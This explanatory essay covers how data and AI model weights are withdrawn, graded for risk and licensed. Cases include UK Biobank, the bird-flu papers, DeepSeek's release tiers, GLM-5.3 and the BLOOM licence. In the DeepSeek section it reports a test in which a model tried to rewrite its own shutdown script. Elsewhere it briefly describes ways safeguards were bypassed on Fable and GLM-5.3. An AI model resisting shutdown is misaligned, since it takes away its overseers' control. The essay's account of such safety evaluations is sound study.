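On 14 April an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. According to UK Biobank (2026), a report by its oversight committee, staff looked through more than 160 listings and found that most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three seemed to offer records of individual people. One advertised health data on all 500,000 volunteers, without their names or addresses.

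The platform stopped researchers from downloading UK Biobank's original files but let them export their results, which they need for publications. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered participants' records and exported them as results. It had no system for checking the contents of exported files. The hospitals involved said that a postgraduate student had used a colleague's login in one case and a temporary employee had done the same in another. UK Biobank could not independently verify these explanations.

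Alibaba removed the listings after the British and Chinese governments intervened, and it set up automatic searches for new ones. UK Biobank banned four hospitals. On 23 April it closed the platform to everyone, cutting off analyses that were still running, and told 28,582 researchers by email. It also contacted about 425,000 participants, of whom 158 had confirmed by 22 May that they were withdrawing. UK Biobank believes nobody bought data through the listings, but an investigator it had hired obtained one set of participants' records.

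Before reopening fully, UK Biobank needs a way to check every file that leaves. It estimates that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is developing an automated system for early 2027. It planned a gradual reopening from September 2026, without downloads at first, according to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*. To regain access, researchers and their institutions must be up to date with their training, annual reports and data deletion.

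The deletion requirement addresses what may be the larger problem, the data researchers already hold. Between 2012 and 2024, tens of thousands of researchers received data to keep on their own computers. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted it. Some researchers have also accidentally posted participants' data online while sharing analysis code. UK Biobank can use platform access to pressure institutions that want to return, but it has less influence over those that have finished their research. Its contract allows audits, and the committee wants it to carry them out.

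Experts disagree about how much harm such leaks could do. On the day of the tip-off, Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, argued that UK Biobank was playing down its leaks and that people in such data are often vulnerable to re-identification. UK Biobank replies that it knows of no case in 14 years in which a participant was identified without their cooperation. That is somewhat reassuring, but anyone who identified a participant for a bad purpose would probably not report it. The oversight committee says there is little hard evidence on the risk and has called for outside research.

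### Withdrawing closed and open models

A company that hosts a closed model can withdraw it much more completely. The US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. ABC News reported that night that the models were gone (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

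The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such evidence, but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

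Anthropic wanted its models back, and its account is the main public source for the government's reasons, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified. Similar controls could affect other companies. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

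In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the weights, as the licence allowed, and soon put them back online.

A developer that wants to withdraw a model after releasing its weights can still ask hosting websites to remove the files. This mostly stops casual users, who may not bother to look for another copy. The developer can also ask companies that run the model for customers to stop offering it, which matters more for very large models because few people own the chips to run them. Neither step removes private copies. Publishing a safer version doesn't remove them either, although many users will switch if the new version is better.

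### What export controls can reach after publication

Governments can compel companies to do what a developer could only request, but publication limits their power too. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. US export rules generally exempt software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, exempting published weights. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply.

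| What a government might restrict | Reach once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Very little, because people in many countries already have them |
| Companies that host the model | Can stop foreign customers from using hosts at home, but those customers may find a host abroad |
| Unpublished improvements and later versions | Strong, until the developer publishes those too |
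| Advanced chips and rented computing power | Can make large models harder to run or retrain, but does little about small ones |

Chip controls are useful partly because chips are physical objects that a few companies make, whereas anyone can copy a file. But they are imprecise, because a chip shortage makes it as hard to run harmless models as dangerous ones.

American export controls also do little to restrict weights that a Chinese company publishes from China, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The US government could restrict American firms that host such a model, but it would need other legal powers to stop Americans from using it in the United States.

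### What early detection is worth

Withdrawal works better when a problem is found early, because fewer copies are in circulation. NIH's open files attracted about 18 downloaders a month, so if the problem had been found after one month, NIH would have lost track of about 18 copies instead of 140. Popular model weights spread much faster. Copies of WizardLM-2 spread beyond its developer's control within a day, and LLaMA leaked about a week after its announcement. A developer that discovers a danger a month after publishing its weights is almost certainly too late to recall them.

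A warning can still be valuable if it reaches people who can prevent the harm another way. Homer's team gave NIH a month's notice, which let it take down its files before the method became public. If researchers find that a published model is good at breaking into a certain kind of software, they can tell the software's makers before telling everyone else. A repair protects the people who install it, however many copies of the model exist. The developer can also hold back its next model until it understands the problem.

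Such warnings often come from outsiders. UK Biobank paid a company to search the internet for its data, but learned of the listings from a stranger's email. Developers of open-weight models depend even more on outside reports, because they can't see what people do with private copies. They should therefore make it easy to report problems and have staff ready to act on reports.

Developers can also share the weights with only a small group of known partners for the first few weeks before publishing them in full. If a partner finds a serious danger, the developer can ask every partner to delete its copy, as NIH did with its faulty dataset.

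## Deciding whether something is too dangerous to release

Nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it, so any judgement about its danger has to come before release. Particle physicists have never had to make that judgement, but flu researchers did in 2011, and scientists, journals and governments argued for most of a year over whether to publish two papers.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It had never spread easily between people, and scientists disagreed about whether it could. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to test this. Each made a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. NIH had helped fund both projects. Fouchier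 submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts that could only give advice. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but cut the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never asked for cuts before. Both journals were willing to make them if the government found a way to pass the details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

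The board had little evidence beyond the two manuscripts and its members' own expertise. Nobody had a good estimate of how likely misuse was, or of whether a virus that spread among ferrets would also spread among people. The board reasoned that a pandemic could be so deadly that even a small chance of one was too much. Many flu researchers replied that countries tracking the virus in poultry needed to know which mutations were warning signs. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for discussion, but the pause lasted a year.

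The plan to share the details with approved people failed within weeks. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories and health ministries around the world to trust, and no organisation had the authority or the staff to do it. Export rules and freedom-of-information law also made it hard for the US government to hold the full papers and give them only to people it chose. Countries that had supplied virus samples expected to see what scientists learned from them. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay.

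The US board met again in late March. It read revised manuscripts, heard from both researchers and received a classified briefing on the threat. Fouchier made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, a point many people had misunderstood. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had designed the meeting to produce that outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government, which treated the paper as an export, had given him a licence.

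The board changed its advice partly because the evidence had become clearer and partly because redaction had proved unworkable. It is hard to tell how much each reason counted. No misuse of the papers has come to light since, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because misusing them still required a specialised laboratory and years of training. The need for training is less of a barrier with an AI model, which can supply some of the skill its user lacks.

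On 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened, the government issued a policy meant to catch such cases earlier. Federal agencies had to identify the projects they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether any involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If one did, the agency and the researchers had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. The government has kept rewriting these rules. It stopped funding some experiments in 2014, resumed in 2017 under a new review process, and adopted a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, a presidential order paused the riskiest work again and called for a replacement for the 2024 policy.

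The shift to earlier review is the most useful part of this history for AI developers. By the time the board read the flu papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. An AI developer that waits until the weights are finished to consider the danger has missed its chance to decide what the model learns.

### Hazard grades and Evo 2

Biological AI models learn from data such as genome sequences and laboratory measurements, so some researchers want to control the most dangerous data. In early 2026 Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after the safety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. The levels would reflect how much the data could help a model learn something harmful, unlike CERN's data levels, which reflect how much the data have been processed. Most biological data would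 be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. Data showing how changes to a dangerous virus affect traits such as its ability to spread would be near the top, and researchers would have to be vetted and use a secure computing system to work with them.

With grades like these, a laboratory would know before an experiment how it could share the results. The flu researchers found out only after writing their papers. But whoever assigns the grades has to guess what a future model could learn from a dataset, and two datasets that are harmless on their own may be more worrying together. Grades also do little about data that are already public.

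The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, faced this problem with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Evo 2 can predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, and it can write new DNA sequences. The institute published the weights, code and training data in February 2025, but it had trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. As intended, the model did badly on those viruses, which also made it less useful to scientists who study them for good reasons.

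The excluded genomes were still in public databases, and another group later recovered some of the missing ability by further training a smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. The exclusion stops casual users and makes misuse more work, but someone with the right data and some skill can partly undo it.

Language model developers can filter training data too. In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences for open weights. In recent studies, models trained without hazardous material resisted harmful retraining much better than models with safeguards added after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. Some methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge fail after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information that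 someone gives it later. It probably also works better for biology than for hacking, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

### How DeepSeek grades a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for deciding which weights to release. The company offers models through its website and a paid service for programmers, and also publishes weights for download. It now assesses hosted access and weight release separately, so a model it considers safe to host may not qualify for download.

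It starts by testing the model in four risk areas. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists these as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's evaluators ask, in each area, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) explains that ability and inclination are separate questions because a model may be able to deceive people but show no tendency to do so. The lack of a harmful tendency is less reassuring when the weights are open, because someone else can retrain the model to behave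 differently.

DeepSeek then repeats the tests without the safeguards that run on its own servers, since people who download the weights don't get those. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without these safeguards and 12 per cent with them.

The next step is to compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. DeepSeek grades the model separately in each risk area, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best in the world at one dangerous task.

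| Grade | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The L2 requirements and a documented safety margin |

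A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek takes precautions. If the margin is too small, DeepSeek will not release the weights. A high grade in one area is enough to trigger the stricter rules. At L2 and above, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages.

DeepSeek promises to state in each new model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model. But it sets no numerical limits and has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders will therefore not always know why its experts were satisfied.

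### How a grade falls

DeepSeek's grades depend on other companies' models as well as its own. Suppose a developer has an unreleased model called Heron that scores 60 on a test of hacking skill. The developer never changes Heron, but other developers' models keep improving.

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest closed model | Heron's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45 | 58 | L3 |
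| April | 50 | 70 | L2 |
| September | 64 | 78 | L1 |

In January the developer can publish Heron only with a documented safety margin. By April the developer needs the committee's approval but not the margin. By September it needs neither, even though Heron can do as much damage as it could in January, because anyone who wants a hacking model can download a better one.

This is sensible if the September release of the stronger open model was acceptable, since holding Heron back would then protect nobody, but less sensible if that release was a mistake. A rival with lower standards could publish a dangerous model, and every weaker model would then move down to L1, where DeepSeek's policy no longer requires a comparison with its red lines.

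If open models keep lagging closed ones in hacking ability by as much as Epoch AI estimated in October, a model that matched the best closed models would fall to L1 in a little over half a year, even if its developer did nothing.

### The Concordia–Z.ai framework and Inkling

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework in November 2026, a few weeks before DeepSeek's policy. It has three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. They should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to vetted users, and suspend the release of a red-zone model.

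DeepSeek's grades compare a model with its rivals, while the zones depend more on what could happen in the world. Tse and colleagues would have developers consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. A model that is too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable next year if hospitals and power companies improve their defences. This approach addresses the danger of release more directly than comparing test scores does, but it is much harder to apply. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four considerations and ask developers for an overall judgement.

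Tse and colleagues also think the danger threshold should be lower for open weights than for hosted models. A host can block requests and ban users, so it can safely offer a somewhat more capable model. For open weights, they want developers to test what a skilled, well-funded team could make the model do by retraining it. Such a test matters even if most criminals lack the skill, because one expert can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

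Unlike DeepSeek, they leave out loss of control, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The gap between 40 and 12 per cent in Concordia AI's own shutdown test is a reason to reconsider. It is only one test of one model, but it suggests that hosted safeguards, which a download lacks, can restrain some of this behaviour.

In July 2026, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It explained its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Neither model was at the frontier, so the company mainly asked whether they would add meaningful risk beyond that of existing open models.

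Thinking Machines considered more than whether Inkling was better than other models at dangerous tasks. A model that is no more capable than others can still do more harm if it is easier to adapt or handles images and sound as well as text. The company ran its own tests, some of them in 17 languages, and retrained the model to see how dangerous it could become. It also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI, for example, tested Inkling on weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

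This process was more thorough than most open models get, and the outside testers make it more credible. The decision was also fairly easy, since stronger open models already existed. On DeepSeek's scale, Inkling would probably have been L1. The company's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, but it has not yet shown how it would apply that rule to a model stronger than every other open one.

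### The dispute over GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, Axios reported. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing weights on safety grounds before. Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

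Critics think Z.ai should have held the weights back for longer. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated attempts, and concluded that the model significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. Epoch AI's researchers used it to build working Firefox attacks from published security fixes. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

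Z.ai argued in its defence that small security teams and developers of free software need good tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools. Baptista and Chen reported this argument in August, along with the critics' reply that safeguards are hard to enforce once other people can alter the model.

Supporters of open weights have a good example from that summer. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, asked a commercial frontier model for help fighting off an attacker. The model refused, so the company used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Safeguards that can't distinguish defenders from attackers sometimes block defenders, but those with their own copy of a model don't need a provider's permission to use it.

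Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated. Papadatos says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. That seems right, since hospitals often run old software and have few security staff. Delangue's argument is stronger for companies like his, which can respond within hours.

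People also disagree more broadly about power. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they stop control over AI from becoming too concentrated. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, and his company sells chips to people who run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models.

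Many of the findings are compatible. For example, GLM-5.3 can be months behind the best closed models and still give criminals something new, because closed models are monitored and most criminals cannot use them freely. People still disagree about whether defenders gain more from the weights than attackers do. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks worked after a fix became public but before users received it. If software makers can shorten that delay, the same model becomes less dangerous.

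GLM-5.3 would not have had an obvious grade on DeepSeek's scale. Epoch AI's results put it above other open models and below the best closed ones, which would make it L2 for cyberattacks. But it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. A developer that relied on CyberGym alone might have graded it L3. The choice of test could therefore decide whether a release needs a documented safety margin, and under DeepSeek's policy the company makes that choice.

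### Small steps and marginal risk

DeepSeek's lower grades and the Inkling decision are both based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. Judging releases this way prevents pointless restrictions. NIH reasoned similarly when it reopened access to its summary statistics in 2018. Anyone who wants to ban an open model should be able to say what it lets a criminal do that existing tools do not.

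OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how comparing a new model with existing ones works and why it can mislead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release seemed to add little. But the best models in the comparison were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so capability was already high even though the increase was small.

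Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose existing open models pose a risk of 100 on some scale, and developers agree to publish only models that add no more than 5. The first release raises the level to 105, which becomes the new baseline for everyone. After ten such releases, the level is 150. Every release followed the rule, but nobody decided that 150 was acceptable. A single developer could cause the same increase, because each model it publishes raises the baseline for its next one.

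Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review how much the total risk has changed. That would help, but any developer can still say that its contribution was small. Comparing every release with the level of risk at a fixed date would stop the drift. However, it would also forbid releases that had become harmless because comparable models were already available, which is the waste that marginal risk was meant to avoid.

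Fixed red lines are a better answer, provided they still apply when rivals have crossed them. A developer could use marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs, and still refuse to publish one that could, for example, help an amateur cause mass casualties. The refusal might do little good if a similar model were already public, but if every developer uses that as grounds to publish, none has a reason to stop.

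Risk also depends on defences. If defenders repair software faster than models improve, ten small steps in capability may add less than ten steps in harm. The flu board heard a similar argument, that publishing the mutations might help health officials spot a dangerous virus early. Developers who rely on this argument should be able to say which defences have improved, and by how much.

It is fairer to compare an open model with other open models, as Thinking Machines did, than with a closed, monitored model, which a criminal can't use in the same way. Zhang points out that people often struggle to agree on a baseline. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

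### Who should judge

Most AI companies judge their own models. They know the models best and can decide quickly, but they also stand to gain or lose money from the decision. DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal, policy and product. It may invite outside experts but does not have to. The company also promises to keep the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases. This separation is weaker than the one at dbGaP, where data access committees are independent of the scientists who produced the data.

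Liu doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit, and Zhang notes that such policies remain largely untested. Still, Liu reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work. Anthropic could make or reverse that decision without anyone else's agreement.

In May 2022 four Stanford researchers, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich, proposed a review board for the whole field. A researcher would tell the board which model she wanted to study, what access she needed and how she would manage the risks. The board would discuss the request and make a recommendation, and the developer would decide. The Stanford group hoped that common standards would develop from many such cases, as they do in scientific peer review.

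The proposal suited 2022, when the main complaint was that academics could not study large models. It would be harder to apply to releasing weights to everyone, because there is no individual applicant to assess. The developer would also still make the final decision. A board can still have influence without formal power. The US biosecurity board had none, but it held up two papers for months because the government and the journals took it seriously. No review board for AI models has been taken that seriously, and the Stanford board never got started.

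The European Union went further in July 2025, when it published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Union (2025) says the code's safety chapter covers the risks of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with EU law. Companies that sign must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. They usually have to bring in outside evaluators too. The four main risks in the code are the same as DeepSeek's.

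The code also lets a company do less testing if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one, provided the company has no good reason to think the earlier model's risks were unacceptable. DeepSeek's scale has no such condition. It uses the strongest open-weight model as the reference point whether or not releasing that model was wise. Adding the condition would fix much of the problem with Heron's falling grade.

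Under the code, the company still makes the first decision, but a regulator can see its reasoning and challenge it, which is an improvement on a committee of employees. For open weights, though, the regulator would have to challenge the decision before release. The code's reach is also limited, since Meta refused to sign and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Governments could make the decision themselves. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, when the weights were already public, so the findings could help defenders but not affect the release. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models covers only certain closed ones. That leaves out open-weight models like GLM-5.3, for which a review before release would matter most.

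China's government is the one with the power to intervene in the release of most of the strongest open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to. Open models bring these companies attention and customers, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. But President Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026 called for security and control as well as openness, and Webster thinks the government has not settled how to balance them. He considers it quite possible that hacking threats to China's own interests would lead it to intervene.

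## Terms of use and whether they bind

A developer that publishes its weights can still attach conditions, from a request for credit to a ban on military use. Scientific collaborations have long done the same with data. Some only ask users to behave well, while others require the user's university to sign a contract.

### A courtesy, a contract and a waiver

The scientists who met in Fort Lauderdale in 2003 asked data users to let the data producers publish first, but they relied on courtesy and didn't require anyone to sign anything. They also suggested that users talk to the producers beforehand in some cases. *Genomic data sharing* reprints a short form of their request.

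A researcher who wants data from dbGaP must accept the Data Use Certification, a contract between her, her university and NIH. She may use the data only for her approved project, and may not contact participants or their families, sell the data, or generate images of participants' faces. After reporting a breach, the university has three working days to send a written account of what happened and how it will prevent a repeat. NIH can then investigate and cut off access to all its controlled genomic data, including datasets unrelated to the breach. The contract sets no fines, but a genetics department that lost this access would struggle to do its work.

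An older version of NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* also made users sign a promise to observe the agency's publication moratorium, a matter that Fort Lauderdale left to courtesy.

The LHC experiments ask for little more than a citation. They waive their copyright through CC0, a public-domain dedication, and CERN says it does not endorse what users produce.

| | Fort Lauderdale's request | NIH's contract | CERN's waiver |
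|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody, legally | The researcher and her university | Nobody |
| What users should not do | Publish the main analysis before the producers | Identify participants, pass the data on, or use them for another project | Leave out the citation or claim CERN's endorsement |
| How a breach would come to light | Someone reads the paper | The university reports it, or NIH finds it | Someone reads the paper |
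| Who could act | Journals and funders | The university and NIH | Nobody, beyond asking for a correction |

### HapMap's click-through licence

The International HapMap Project tried to get a binding promise from users of its data without paperwork. The $130 million project began in October 2002 and mapped common patterns of genetic variation, using DNA from 270 people in China, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. It made most of its data freely available, but the organisers worried about the genotypes, which record the DNA letters each person has at particular positions. A company could combine the genotypes with its own data, patent the result, and then stop others from using HapMap's data freely. Critics called this "parasitic patenting".

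Anyone who wanted HapMap's genotypes had to accept a licence with a mouse click. Users agreed not to block other people's use of the data and to share it only with people who had accepted the same licence. HapMap needed the limit on sharing because a contract binds only the people who accept it. As *Synthetic Biology* explains, someone who got the data from a colleague would otherwise have had no obligation to the project.

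The limit kept HapMap's genotypes out of public databases such as Ensembl, where geneticists normally looked, because visitors to those databases had not accepted the licence. It also prevented researchers from publishing the data in the usual way. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, still restricts sharing to its own account holders, according to *Making genomic data FAIR through effective Data Portals*.

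HapMap dropped the licence in December 2004. NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004) gives the reasons. By then the project had released about a million variants, the company Perlegen had published 1.6 million more, and new methods made it easy to find the patterns in them. The consortium concluded that the patterns were now obvious and therefore couldn't be patented. If its reading of patent law was right, publishing more data protected HapMap better than the licence had, because it also prevented patents by people who had never clicked to accept the licence.

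NIH is now less strict about patents. In its Data Use Certification, NIH urges users not to claim rights over findings that come directly from the data, but does not forbid such claims.

### BigScience and the BLOOM model

BigScience was an attempt to build a large language model the way physicists build a detector. Its inspirations included the measurement of the Higgs boson's mass, the sequencing of the human genome and the detection of gravitational waves (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022, *BigScience*). The project began in late 2020 with talks between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and two managers from the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Companies were training most large models in private, and the organisers wanted outside researchers to be able to build one and study it.

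They took several habits from big physics. They shared a machine that few of them could have used alone, divided into working groups with their own chairs, and tried to make decisions by consensus. The number of working groups grew from ten to thirty. More than 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (2022), although Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions from only 308 of them, who lived in 38 countries.

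BigScience was temporary, unlike the physics collaborations, which have staff, long-term funding and a host laboratory. It lasted about a year and a half and never became a legal entity. Its time on the supercomputer had a fixed deadline. The participants would have preferred to settle how to govern the training data before collecting them, but they had to do much of both at the same time.

The group writing BigScience's ethical charter alternated fortnightly video meetings with written comments. Few other people took part until there was a draft to argue about. Participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which included people who had no time for the meetings but left less room to discuss individual points. BigScience did not rank the charter's values, because its members came from many cultures. It borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can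 coexist, and gave every member the right to object.

A charter like this has little force over outsiders. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) note in *Stronger Together* that a company can discipline employees who violate its code of ethics, but in AI development it is often hard to say who is responsible. They wanted charters, licences and technical documentation to support each other. For BLOOM, the charter set out the participants' values, the documentation described the model's limits, and the licence turned both into rules for users.

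BigScience (2022) dated its behavioural-use licence 19 May, two months before it released BLOOM's 176 billion weights. This type of licence lets people copy and change a model but forbids certain uses. The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, forbids thirteen uses, including harassing people, giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The list drew on the model's documentation, the participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The list bans anything illegal but does not mention weapons, hacking or military use.

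Anyone who passes BLOOM on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. This also applies to altered versions and to new models trained to imitate BLOOM's answers. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although nobody can remotely switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

The licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, so it is unclear which of more than a thousand volunteers would sue to enforce it. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) raises a similar problem with a later version of the licence. If a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone, it is unclear whether BigScience, the company or the victim has the right to sue.

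Some people did take the terms seriously, though a spammer probably would not. On yjernite's public feedback page, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected to the rule about disclosing machine-written text. The researcher worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people get around censorship, and the method fails if the text is labeled. A BigScience member promised to discuss the objection.

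The charter was supposed to change over time, but the project that wrote it ended in 2022, and newer models soon overtook BLOOM. The licence lasted longer. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, adapted it for their own model, and the people who wrote it later adapted it for use with any model, as OpenRAIL-M. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* tells developers that enforcement is up to them, and that the restrictions can deter misuse even if nobody enforces them.

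### How the Llama and MIT licences differ from BLOOM's

Meta's Llama licence also forbids a list of uses, but it protects Meta's business too. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need Meta's permission to use it, which affects only a handful of rivals. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model's answers to improve other language models. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required the names of the resulting models to begin with "Llama".

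The MIT licence, which programmers have used since the 1980s, is under 200 words long. It lets people do anything with the material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice.

| | BLOOM | Llama 3.1 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Thirteen, including medical advice and undisclosed machine-written text | A longer list, including military use and weapons | None |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed, except for the largest companies | Allowed |
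| What users must pass on | The restrictions and the licence | The licence and a "Built with Llama" notice | The copyright and licence notice |
| Who could enforce it | BigScience's participants | Meta | The copyright holder, but only over a missing notice |

DeepSeek originally released its V2 and V3 models under licences that restricted how people could use them. In January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, and that March it released an updated V3 under the same licence. Z.ai chose the MIT licence for GLM-4.5 in July 2025. Moonshot used it for Kimi K2 but added a requirement that very large commercial services display the model's name. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models under the Apache licence, which is about as permissive.

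A permissive licence attracts users because a company's lawyers already know it and don't have to work out what counts as medical advice. It also makes the decision to publish the developer's last chance to limit misuse, so internal rules like DeepSeek's grades matter more.

### How common the restrictions are, and how they get lost

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face using them rose from 1 per cent in September 2022 to 10 per cent in January 2023 and 24 per cent a year later. Image generators were the largest group of models with these licences, because of Stable Diffusion. Measured by downloads, the licences ranked only fourth.

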